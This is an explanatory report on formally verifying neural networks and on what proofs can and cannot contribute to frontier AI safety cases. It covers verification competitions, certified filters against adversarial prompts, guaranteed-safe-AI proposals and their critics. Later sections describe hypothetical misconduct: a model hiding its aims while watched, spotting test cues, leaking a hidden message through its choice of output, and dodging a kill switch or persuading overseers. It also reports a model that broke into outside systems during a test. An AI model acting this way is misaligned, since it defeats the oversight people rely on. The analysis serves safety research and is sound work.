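Straight-line bounds also become too loose in larger networks, so good verifiers combine them with splitting. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools in that year's competition all did this on GPUs.

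### Why some networks are hard to verify

Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could have up to 2^300 of them. A verifier can usually discard large groups of cases at once, but probably no method is fast for every network. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A counterexample is therefore easy to check, but a method that always found one quickly, or quickly showed that none exists, would also lead to fast solutions for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

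The reason is that we can write a logic puzzle as a network. Suppose one condition of the puzzle is "A or B or not C", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron max(0, C − A − B) outputs 1 if A and B are false and C is true, the only case that breaks the condition, and 0 otherwise. We can add one such neuron for each condition, and a few more that penalise inputs other than 0 and 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes all the penalties zero, so a verifier that can determine whether such an input exists can solve the puzzle.

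This result is about the worst case, and many problems are much easier. One set of problems in the 2026 competition consisted of 100 networks built from such puzzles, with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The competition's main track had 3,373 problems about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The participants voted on which problems to include, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often a verifier would succeed on a developer's own network. The following table gives α,β-CROWN's results for some of the problem sets.

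| Networks | Approximate number of weights | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Classifiers for 100 types of image | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGGNet-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

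A frontier model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet-16, the largest network in the competition. It would be about 13 million times as large as the competition's vision transformers, which are a closer comparison because language models are also transformers. The VGGNet-16 problems were also easier than the network's size suggests, because each covered changes to a single photograph, and some allowed only one pixel to change.

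In a safety case, a certificate for one of these photographs supports the narrow claim that the classifier correctly labels that image and every image sufficiently close to it. The developer would need other evidence to conclude that the classifier recognises stop signs in general, for instance in fog or behind a branch.

The collision avoidance networks show what verification can do when the inputs have a clear meaning. They take five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and recommend a turn. One property in *Reluplex* is that a network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. A proof of this property covers every such encounter within the stated ranges, so it could directly support a claim about the system's safety. The 47 counterexamples would be equally useful, since each rebuts a claim that might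 have gone into the safety case.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained in this way. One of them correctly classified 83.5% of test images, and the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% would still be classified correctly if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. A wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could certify only 60.3% of its answers and ran out of time on 14.3%. For changes of up to 8/255, the narrower design was only 57.2% accurate, with 35.5% certified.

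### False proofs

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 50 problems that tests for these bugs. Its designers trained networks to have counterexamples that are hard to find, so any claimed proof would be false. NeuralSAT, the runner-up that year, reported proofs for 12 of the problems, and another tool, CORA, reported proofs for 18.

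Such mistakes are harder to detect when nobody knows the right answer. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of the vision transformer problems, 77 more than the competition's winner. ACT may have been right, but the set's designers had mostly removed problems with known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of catching a false proof.

These verifiers usually report that a property holds without producing a proof that a small, separate checker could confirm, so anyone relying on the result has to trust the whole verifier. The competition's organisers eventually want to require proofs that others can check. Such proofs would be especially useful as AI systems begin to write verifiers. Claude, for example, wrote most of Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition after two months of development and gave no wrong answers in the main track.

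### Rounding can invalidate a certificate

Even a verifier without bugs may prove a property of a network that differs from the one that runs, because most verifiers reason about exact numbers, whereas computers round. In the usual 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 has no exact representation, so a computer rounds it to 2^53. Subtracting 2^53 then gives 0, but subtracting 2^53 before adding 1 gives 1. The order of operations can change with the hardware or software.

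*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses this example to argue that bounding the exact network is the wrong goal. It presents networks that detect such details of the computer they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier tested. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown how to construct images that break a verifier's guarantee, and concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding provides no guarantee against malicious inputs.

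Rounding has also affected competition results. In 2025 a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 problems about image classifiers, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29 of the same 200, so at least 19 problems had both a reported proof and a reported counterexample. The organisers counted none of NNV's main-track results as wrong when a counterexample had to break the property exactly on their own computers, but they counted 19 as wrong when they allowed a deviation of one millionth. NNV also has a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain part of the conflict. In 2026 the organisers settled on a single version of the software for checking counterexamples, which made the results reproducible, but a different version could still give a different answer in borderline cases.

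One solution is to prove a margin larger than any possible rounding error. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) covers certificates that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change. Suppose the correct label's score leads by 0.2, and that lead can shrink at most four times as fast as the input changes. Then no input change below 0.05 can alter the label. If rounding could reduce the lead by 0.04, the safe limit would fall from 0.05 to 0.04. Another is to use networks that compute with whole numbers, which avoids floating-point rounding.

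A safety case that relies on a certificate for a network computed in exact arithmetic must also show that the result holds for the deployed network, which rounds its calculations. For an ordinary classifier with a large margin, tests and a rough bound on rounding error may be enough. If an attacker could have influenced the training or chosen the inputs, the developer needs a proof that covers the arithmetic the deployed network uses.

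### Weaker guarantees for language models

Strong bounds for language models are hard to get in practice, according to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop of researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation. One reason is the models' size. Another is that text has no natural equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Work on larger models has begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT* (2026), a paper on bounds for GPT models. Most guarantees for language models cover less, for example only a filter in front of the model or only the model's average behaviour.

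**Randomised smoothing** classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. Suppose a filter classifies ten words chosen at random from a 100-word prompt, repeats this thousands of times, and blocks the prompt if it flags most of the samples as harmful. If an attacker replaces two words, about 81% of the samples will contain neither of them, so the attack can change the filter's answer on at most 19%. If the filter would have flagged 75% of samples from the original prompt, it will still flag at least 56% from the altered one and block it too.

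This supports the claim that an attacker cannot get that particular prompt past the filter by replacing any two words. The claim holds with high confidence, not certainty, because the 75% was estimated from random samples. If the attacker replaces five words, the guaranteed share falls to about 33% and the certificate no longer applies. It also does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole request.

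Certified filters can give a guarantee without any sampling. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proposed a filter called erase-and-check. In its simplest version, it checks the full prompt, then removes up to 20 tokens from the end, one at a time, and checks again after each removal. If an attacker added up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the checked versions is the original request, so the filter will block the prompt if it would have blocked the original.

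The certificate assumes, but doesn't show, that the filter recognises harmful requests in the first place. The extra checks also cause more false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt that goes through 21 checks could have up to a 21% chance of being blocked. The filter has to check many more versions if the attacker may insert tokens anywhere. For a 100-token prompt with up to three inserted tokens, it has to check 166,751 versions.

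The sentence classifiers in the competition are another kind of certified filter. Their designers used a language model to turn each sentence into a point in a 30-dimensional space. They did the same for many rewordings and drew the smallest box that contained all of them. The verifier then had to show that a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. One dataset is about users asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other is about medical questions.

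α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes. Some of these may be harmless, because a point in a box needn't correspond to any real sentence. On the other hand, a new rewording might fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers. A safety case could use it to show that the small network treats everything in the box consistently, but would need tests to show that real rewordings fall inside.

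**Statistical certificates** are about the model's answers. The developer defines a distribution of prompts, for example by combining 1,000 dangerous questions with 50 known tricks for getting round refusals, and samples from it. A person or another model judges the answers. If none of 3,000 answers is harmful, the 3/*n* bound supports the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model gives harmful answers to less than 0.1% of such prompts. A model that receives a million such prompts a day could still give almost 1,000 harmful answers. The developer could also test all 50,000 combinations, but a prompt that uses a 51st trick would still be outside the distribution.

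The bound also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge detects only 80% of harmful answers, the true bound is 0.125%, and if it never detects a certain kind of harm, the certificate doesn't cover that kind. *Science of Safe AI* adds that statistical guarantees can miss rare events and often fail when the inputs change. They are therefore better evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary customers than with attackers.

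A different approach applies model checking to the text itself. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) follows only the most likely next tokens at each step, producing a finite tree of possible answers. With five choices at each step, the tree has about 9.8 million branches after ten tokens. The result is exact for the branches in the tree but does not cover the others. If the chosen tokens had a combined probability of 90% at every step, the tree would cover only 12% of the model's answers after 20 tokens.

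### Compact proofs from interpretability

These methods treat the network as a mass of numbers. If we understood how a network works, we might be able to write a much shorter proof, just as a few lines of algebra covered all 1.8 × 10^28 inputs to the daily-limit program. Interpretability research tries to work out how networks compute their answers.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 tiny transformers they trained to find the largest number in a short list. With four numbers per list and 64 possible values for each, there are about 16.8 million possible lists. The longest proof consists of running the network on every list and counting the right answers.

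A shorter proof uses the fact that these networks give most weight to the largest number in the list and copy whatever they give weight to. The proof can therefore check how the network compares each of the 4,096 pairs of numbers, rather than checking every list, and then combine the worst cases. This takes much less computing, but the worst cases may never occur together, so the guaranteed accuracy is lower than the real accuracy.

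The team tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs tended to give looser bounds on accuracy. Running the networks on every possible input list showed that they were right about 99.9% of the time on average. A proof shorter than this exhaustive check guaranteed an accuracy of at least about 98%, and an even shorter one guaranteed at least about 83%. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate understanding of the network gave tighter bounds.

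The main difficulty was the part of the network that nobody could explain. This part looks like random noise and usually has little effect, but a proof can't assume that. If 100 random errors of size 1 are equally likely to be positive or negative, their sum will typically be about 10. Unless more is known about the errors, a proof has to allow for the worst case, a sum of 100. Over many layers, these allowances can build up until the bound is useless.

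*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs, few enough to check them all. The compact proof took about a third as long as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Proofs based on earlier explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful bound, which showed that those explanations were incomplete.

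A compact proof would support the claim that a model gives the right answer to at least a certain share of a defined set of inputs. This is stronger than a statistical certificate because it doesn't rely on sampling. However, it only guarantees average accuracy, so a model with 99.9% guaranteed accuracy could still fail on the inputs an attacker would choose.

### What faster computers can't solve

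A developer can't prove that a frontier model never gives a harmful answer, for two separate reasons. The model and its input space are too large, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. *Science of Safe AI* also lists these problems separately, saying that formal verification scales badly and often can't deal with properties that depend on meaning.

More computing power can make proofs possible for somewhat larger networks. If each extra neuron doubled the time for a proof, a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about ten more neurons in the same time. Better methods are more promising, and AI systems may well find them, so the largest network in the 2026 competition may not be close to the limit of what can be verified.

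Even unlimited computing speed wouldn't be enough to prove a model safe, because the developer would still have to define which answers count as harmful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An infinitely fast computer could run the model on all of them and list every answer, but it couldn't pick out the harmful ones without that definition. Harm is hard to define because the same chemistry explanation might be useful to a student and dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, and several harmless answers might add up to a harmful one.

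The developer could define harm using another network, so that an answer counts as harmful if a trained classifier gives it a high score. VNN-COMP already has problems of this kind. In one, a network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance, another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to show that the estimate is close to the request. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but not that the car would look the right distance away to a person. Similarly, a proof about the model and the classifier would show that the model never writes an answer that the classifier gives a high score, but the model could still write harmful answers that the classifier misses.

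If the developer does have a good definition that a computer can evaluate quickly, it is usually easier to have an ordinary program check each answer and block the ones that break the rule than to prove anything about the model. For example, if the model must never reveal a certain password in plain text, a short program can search every reply for it, and a proof about that program is much easier than one about a trillion weights.

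Blocking unsafe outputs doesn't work if having no output is also dangerous. A collision avoidance system that gives no advice may be as bad as one that gives the wrong advice, so a proof about the network is worth having there. Blocking also isn't enough when an AI agent's action looks harmless but has harmful consequences. To rule those out, the developer would need a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings.

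## Proofs about an AI system's effects on the world

With a world model, a developer could check the consequences of an agent's action as well as the action itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose building safe AI systems around this idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing can't justify enough confidence in a dangerous system. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

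### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states which effects are acceptable, for instance by limiting the probability of a fatal accident. The verifier checks whether the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

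Suppose an AI agent controls the cooling in the data centre's server room. The specification is that the temperature, which a sensor reads once a minute, never exceeds 35 °C. In the world model, the servers heat the room by between 0 and 2 degrees a minute, and the cooling removes up to 3 degrees, depending on its setting. After each reading, the agent proposes a setting. The verifier approves it only if the next reading would be at most 35 even with the full 2 degrees of heating. Otherwise a simple backup controller runs the cooling at full power, which lowers the temperature by at least 1 degree. So if one reading is at most 35, the next one is too, and therefore so are all later readings.

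The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its settings. The agent could have a trillion weights that nobody understands, or could even be trying to overheat the servers. The proposal's main attraction is that nobody has to verify a huge network. But if a cooling fan breaks, the world model is wrong, and the proof no longer shows that the room is safe.

The model gives a range for the heating because nobody can predict it exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly. The world model would contain a set of things a person might do, and the verifier would have to check all of them.

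They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
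| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated tests guided by the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The proof that the daily-limit program compares its numbers correctly is close to level 5 for world models, because it makes no assumptions about the world outside the computer. Level 4 is a model with a proof that it faithfully simplifies the laws of physics. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. A system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues want a verifier at level 8 or above, which can bound what its search hasn't covered even if the search is unfinished.

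They also show how to allow for mistakes in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. For a plan of 1,000 steps, this bound is about 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but about 37% if ε is one in a thousand.

Somebody has to estimate ε, and a capable agent makes this harder. Suppose the agent searches a million plans for the one with the best predicted result, and the model's predictions are wrong for one plan in 10,000. That is about 100 plans, and the plan that looks best may well be one of them. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would therefore greatly understate the error rate on the plans the agent selects.

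### Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, had gone further in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Omohundro argues that powerful AI systems are likely to find and exploit every weakness in whatever contains them, so only safeguards with proofs will hold.

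The design starts with simple hardware, such as sensors and memory, that comes with proofs based on physics. Engineers would combine these parts into larger systems and prove that each combination is safe. A part would erase its secret keys if someone tampered with it. Where possible, ordinary verified programs would replace neural networks.

In an online discussion, Omohundro supported the claim by saying that Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every safety property a system has can be formally proved. The theorem guarantees a proof from a set of axioms only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure satisfying those axioms. Some true statements about programs don't meet this condition. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and unlock a door if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the door will stay locked,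 but Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that those axioms can't be used to prove that it will.

Real safety systems are rarely so contrived, and Omohundro makes the good practical point that engineers who have sound reasons to think a design is safe should usually be able to turn those reasons into a proof. But some of those reasons will be premises about the physical world, which need other evidence. So proof might be necessary for controlling very capable AI but not sufficient. Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious than the 2023 title. They recommend a range of methods, including testing, and accept that there may be other routes to a quantitative guarantee.

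### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British research funder behind Keystone, has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only when a proof showed the action was safe. It hoped that successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only in this way.

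ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on the underlying theory, including languages for writing world models and specifications. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *ARIA*, describes plans to spend another £14.2 million on software and ways for people to work with it. ARIA set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

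ARIA then changed direction twice. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled the machine learning work shortly before applications closed because frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the required skills anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, attributes this to AI with dangerous uses becoming openly available, contrary to an assumption behind the original plan. People can run openly available models without a gatekeeper, so a gatekeeper can't protect others from that use.

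Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. In the May 2026 programme thesis *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann says that ARIA moved the £18 million into tools for AI-assisted proof and now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The programme will end in late 2027.

ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. In autumn 2026 it offered further teams £2.5–3.5 million each to build critical software with machine-checked proofs. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, a separate team will attack each verified system. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* presents the funding as a test of whether such methods can secure industrial software quickly enough to matter.

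The programme has produced less evidence about physical systems. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. Such models could one day support a guarantee, but deployed systems with quantitative guarantees are still a goal in Ammann's thesis.

ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress, so it isn't evidence that world models failed. But ARIA's funding for applications now goes mainly to software and hardware security, where specifications are easier to write. The programme will therefore produce less evidence than planned on whether anyone can prove useful things about an AI system's effects on the world.

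### Dickson's critique

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names Hatfield-Dodds's talk and Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* as the two most substantive critiques.

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, and nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they couldn't prove that the rover would land. Dickson cites figures suggesting that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

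Even a perfect model of physics would need data about the starting state of what it models. In 2024 Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would require 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that we can't tell from physics alone whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells. They would infer those facts from observations and allow for uncertainty.

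Dickson also points out that no engineered system in the physical world has the kind of guarantee they want. A proof that a drone can't hurt anyone would be worth a great deal of money, so if such proofs were practical, some company would presumably sell one. This argument was stronger when proofs were harder to produce. Dickson expected AI to make proving easier but thought that it wouldn't transform modelling until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Agents now write proofs, which confirms the first prediction but doesn't settle the second, because modelling a human body is very different from modelling Signal's code.

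Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replied that the 2024 proposal doesn't require a failure rate of zero, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This corrects Dickson's description of the proposal, but somebody still has to justify the probabilities in the world model.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection about complexity and answered that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. This is a good reply to someone who prefers informal arguments, but it is less convincing to someone who prefers tests, because a test in the real server room includes faults that the model omits, such as a worn-out fan.

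They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But such a system can choose plans with predictable results, and people may be unable to read the model it uses. A verifier could also approve only predictable plans, but it would then refuse much useful work.

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the hope of finding useful bounds of this kind "risible". The commenter likes the idea of monitoring AI systems while they run, but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. However, a guarantee can depend on conditions that need monitoring. The guarantee for the server room holds only while the servers add at most 2 degrees a minute, so with an alarm for faster heating, the operator would know when to stop relying on it.

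Dickson's last objection is that a customer can't easily tell whether a proof about a machine applies to the machine in front of them, which may have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. Ammann's thesis accepts that this is an open problem. Much of the evidence that the proof applies would have to come from physical inspection.

### The DNA synthesis example

A DNA synthesis machine makes DNA molecules from a sequence of letters that a user enters. Dickson and Omohundro disagree about whether such a machine could come with a proof of safety, partly because they have different guarantees in mind.

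*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that would examine any sequence and verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. Dickson thinks that precisely predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

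Omohundro replied that the 2023 paper proposed something much easier. A biosafety board would draw up a list of approved sequences, and a gatekeeper program would stop the machine from making anything else. The program would only have to compare each request with the list, so a proof could cover every possible request without involving any biology, much like the proof about the daily limit.

Dickson is right that nobody can currently provide the first guarantee, and Omohundro is right that the second is feasible, at least for the software. However, the second guarantee relies on the board to decide which sequences are harmless. It also prevents scientists from making a new sequence until the board approves it.

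A list of forbidden sequences would be more convenient but would protect less. A sequence of 30,000 letters has 90,000 variants that differ by one letter and about four billion that differ by two. The specification would have to state which variants are too similar to a forbidden sequence, and biologists would have to judge whether the specification covered all the dangerous ones.

With either list, somebody could rewire the machine or use an older one without a gatekeeper. A safety case could cite the proof to show that an AI model can't obtain unapproved DNA from this machine, but not that it can't obtain it elsewhere.

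### Help with making a weapon

A developer might want to claim that its model doesn't significantly help anyone to make a biological weapon. Ammann's thesis suggests a suitable form for the specification: an upper limit on how much the system may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. For example, the model's answers must not raise any user's chance of success by more than one in a million.

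To check this, the world model would have to predict what each user could achieve with and without the answers, and nobody knows how to build such a model. What a user can achieve depends on their knowledge, equipment and helpers, most of which the developer can't observe.

A developer could prove that every answer passes through a filter before the user sees it. The proof wouldn't show that the filter recognises dangerous answers. If the filter catches 99% of them, and its mistakes are independent, a user who gets the model to produce 100 dangerous answers has a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

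The rest of the case would need subject experts to attack the filter. It would also need experiments that compare how well people perform harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model. Biologists would then have to judge how much they can infer from the results about people's ability to make a weapon. A proof about DNA synthesis machines could also support the case, but only for weapons that require DNA from those machines.

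### Deceptive aims

A safety case might also claim that the model isn't hiding its own aims while behaving well under observation. Nobody has a definition of a hidden aim that a verifier could check against a trillion weights. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with requiring an AI system never to give advice it "believes" to be harmful, because we have no reliable way to extract a model's beliefs.

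A specification about behaviour would be easier to write. It could require the model to act the same way in any two situations that differ only in whether somebody is watching. This resembles noninterference, with the presence of an observer as the secret. However, the developer would need a complete list of clues that somebody is watching, and the model might detect one the developer missed, such as the slightly artificial wording of a test.

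The developer could prove that the software never passes the model any data about monitoring, such as a setting that is on only during tests. The model then couldn't respond to that setting, whatever its aims, but it could still respond to artificial wording in the tests.

A gatekeeper checks each output, so nobody has to establish the model's aims, but a deceptive model could exploit any freedom that the specification leaves. If 1,024 different outputs are acceptable, the model can send an accomplice a 10-bit message (2^10 = 1,024) by choosing among them. Sorting a list of different numbers has only one correct output, while many different programs can correctly sort such a list. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how much economically valuable work would remain if people used such systems only for tasks with a single correct answer.

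Evidence for the rest would have to come from interpretability research, the model's training history, and tests that the model can't tell apart from real use.

### Persuasion on a large scale

A proof that a model won't manipulate public opinion would have to rest on a specification that separates manipulation from honest persuasion. Checking whether each sentence is true wouldn't be enough. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when shown out of context. The model also can't determine whether a user will keep its answer private, post it online or put it in a political speech.

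The world model would need to describe how people react. The same commenter asks how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology, one that leaves out no possible reaction. A model in which a reader might believe anything after any message would be sound, but no message would pass verification. Narrowing the range of reactions would make the model useful, but somebody would have to show that real people stay within that range.

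A developer can prove that a system obeys limits on quantity and requirements for labelling. For example, a proof could show that no account sends more than 100 messages a day, or that every message carries a signature identifying it as AI output. But somebody with 10,000 accounts could still send a million messages a day, and readers might never check the signatures. The gateway's limit of a billion bytes would hardly help, because it allows a million messages of 1,000 bytes each.

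Experiments would have to measure how much the model changes people's views, and investigators would have to look for coordinated campaigns. Small effects are hard to detect but can matter in a close election. If the model persuaded one voter in 1,000 to switch sides, 100,000 people would switch in an electorate of 100 million. If opinion was evenly divided, an experiment would need about two million people in each of two groups for that difference to be twice the standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance.

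### Loss of human control

The last claim is that people can always stop the system. Proof can contribute more here because part of the specification is about machines. Dalrymple and colleagues say achievable early goals include AI hardware with a provable kill switch, a fixed lifetime or a restriction to one location.

Suppose each chip runs only while it has a signed permit that expires after an hour. If the people in charge stop issuing permits, every chip stops within an hour. An AI system could block a remote kill switch's signal by cutting the connection, but under this design, cutting the connection would stop new permits from arriving and shut the system down. A proof that the chips will stop assumes that their clocks are reliable, since anyone who can set a clock back can make a permit last longer.

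The full claim also covers copies of the model on other hardware. It depends on the transfer claim because the developer can't stop a stolen copy by withholding permits if the copy runs on chips that don't require them. The specification would also have to cover the people who decide whether to issue permits. The system might persuade them that nothing is wrong, or they might depend on it so much that stopping it would itself cause a disaster.

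Switching off an AI system can be dangerous even when everyone agrees to it, as when the system is driving a car in traffic. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a trustworthy backup system that can take over safely. A proof could show that the backup keeps the car within specified limits, given a model of the car and the road.

Some of the remaining evidence could come from drills in which staff stop the real system without warning and measure how long it takes. The developer would also need an inventory of every computer that holds a copy of the weights. The hardest thing to show would be that the people in charge would notice a problem in time and stop the system even if this cost the company a lot of money.

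## How frontier AI safety cases and laws treat proof

Civil aviation has detailed rules about when a proof can replace a test, but frontier AI has no equivalent. Developers mostly choose the evidence for their own safety cases, and the laws largely require them to adopt, publish and follow a risk management process. How much a proof can contribute depends on the kind of argument the developer is making.

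### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts possible safety arguments into four types. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute later built directly on this work, according to Feakins and colleagues.

- **Inability:** the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if somebody wanted it to. The evidence comes from tests of what it can do.
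- **Control:** the safeguards around the model would stop it from causing a catastrophe even if it tried. The evidence comes mainly from attacks on those safeguards by people or other models.
- **Trustworthiness:** the model wouldn't cause a catastrophe even if it could. The evidence is about its behaviour, its training and, where possible, its internal workings.
- **Deference:** a credible AI adviser judges the model to be safe. The evidence is whatever makes the adviser credible.

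Proofs help most with control arguments, because many safeguards are ordinary software with rules people can write down. The transfer claim is part of a control argument, since the gateway has to work whatever the model or a thief does.

Developers rely on tests to support an inability claim (that a model can't do a dangerous task), because nobody can write the formal specification of the task that a proof would need. Proof would otherwise seem to suit the claim, which covers every prompt, tool and trick that anyone might try. Failed attempts can't fully establish it, however many there are, though one success is enough to refute it. Trustworthiness arguments have the same problem, because nobody can formally specify hidden aims.

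Proof can reduce the need to defer to an AI adviser. People can run a proof checker instead of taking the adviser's word that the gateway is secure, as long as the adviser didn't also write the specification.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses mathematics differently. It describes an AI research agent trained through debate, in which AI systems win by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. Theorems about the debate game can support the claim that honest play is a winning strategy. The developer would still need evidence that training has produced a model that plays the game well and that the model stays honest after deployment.

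### The cyber inability template

The UK institute's best-known template is for an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. It is written in Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, and the argument has four stages:

1. The developer describes specific ways in which the model could cause harm, for example by helping a novice to break into a power company's network.
2. For each one, the developer chooses proxy tasks that testers can measure, such as breaking into a practice server.
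3. The developer decides how to run the tests, including which tools the model gets and how many attempts.
4. If the model fails the tests, the developer infers that it lacks the ability to cause the harm.

None of these stages requires a proof. A developer could prove that the scoring program never records a success as a failure, but the main doubts are about whether the proxy tasks predict how the model would perform in real attacks and whether the testers drew out its full capabilities. Suppose the model breaks into the practice server an average of once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 100 attempts has about a 90% chance of producing no successes, while an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts is almost certain to succeed.

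Feakins and colleagues object to a step in one such argument where test evidence directly supports the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The step needs one because it isn't obvious how tests based on known attacks could rule out an unknown kind.

Developers of the strongest models are also losing the option of using inability arguments about hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026 after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. A model that reaches "Critical", the top category in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A developer with such a model has to argue from control or trustworthiness instead,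 which makes proof more relevant than it was when the template appeared in 2024.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In its September 2026 guidelines on training runs, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

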